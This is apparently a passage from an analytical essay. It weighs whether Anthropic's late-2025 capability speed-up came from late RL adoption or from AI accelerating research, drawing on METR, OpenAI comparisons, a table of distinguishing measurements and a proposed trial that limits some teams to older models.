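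The other difficulty is that pretraining has also improved faster. According to figures Jared Kaplan published in December, Anthropic's pretraining loss fell by 0.029 in the 16 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, then by 0.025 in the five months to its strongest internal model in November. Some of Fable 5's training may have happened months before its release, which would make the contrast smaller. Still, more RL would not reduce pretraining loss, so late RL can't fully explain progress since the summer.

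METR and nostalgebraist disagree more about what happened after late 2025 than about late 2025 itself. METR accepts that other causes were important at first, and RL could be one of them. Its 80% figure refers to October 2026.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The explanations lead to different expectations about several things that a company or an outside evaluator could measure.

| Measurement | If RL arrived late | If AI is speeding up research |
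|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RL compute, month by month | A sharp rise around late 2025 | No special change at the break |
| Compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss | Falls at the old rate | Falls faster |
| OpenAI's capability trend | Stays at the slope it reached in 2024 | Steepens again as its agents improve |
| Research teams limited to older models | Progress almost as fast as before | Progress much more slowly |

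According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw Anthropic's data on pretraining, RL and the training compute used in each, so the first two rows may have informed its judgement. Outsiders can see the losses but not the compute used to reach them, so they can't tell whether a falling loss comes from larger runs, better methods or both. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly reporting how much of the research AI performs and how the company divides its compute. The compute figures would also help to test Tadepalli's argument.

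OpenAI is the most useful comparison because it went through the RL speed-up first. Its researchers now use coding agents heavily. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a LessWrong post, reads OpenAI's own charts as showing that use of coding tools and tokens had grown by about 900% since July. Code per contributor, taken naively, would suggest an eightfold gain in productivity, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of compute could explain this, although researchers might also be running larger or better-chosen experiments.

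OpenAI's results since then are ambiguous. Its capability scores had shown no clear second break by late November, which fits the explanation that Anthropic adopted RL late. But Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. AI help could be one reason, though gw attributes the change to two years of human research that OpenAI finally put into practice.

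More scores may not settle the question. If Anthropic's slope steepened further, that would favour AI help as the explanation, because RL already seems to take a large share of training compute and that share can't keep multiplying. A steady slope would fit both explanations, since AI's contribution may have to keep growing just to offset harder research problems.

The last row describes the most direct test, and METR's pilot already has the right design. A company could randomly assign some teams to last year's models for several months and compare how much each team's work improves the next model. This would set back a company in a close race, and the teams would have to work on real research, where experiments wait for chips and many ideas fail. The test would measure AI's effect on progress itself, which polls and counts of code don't.
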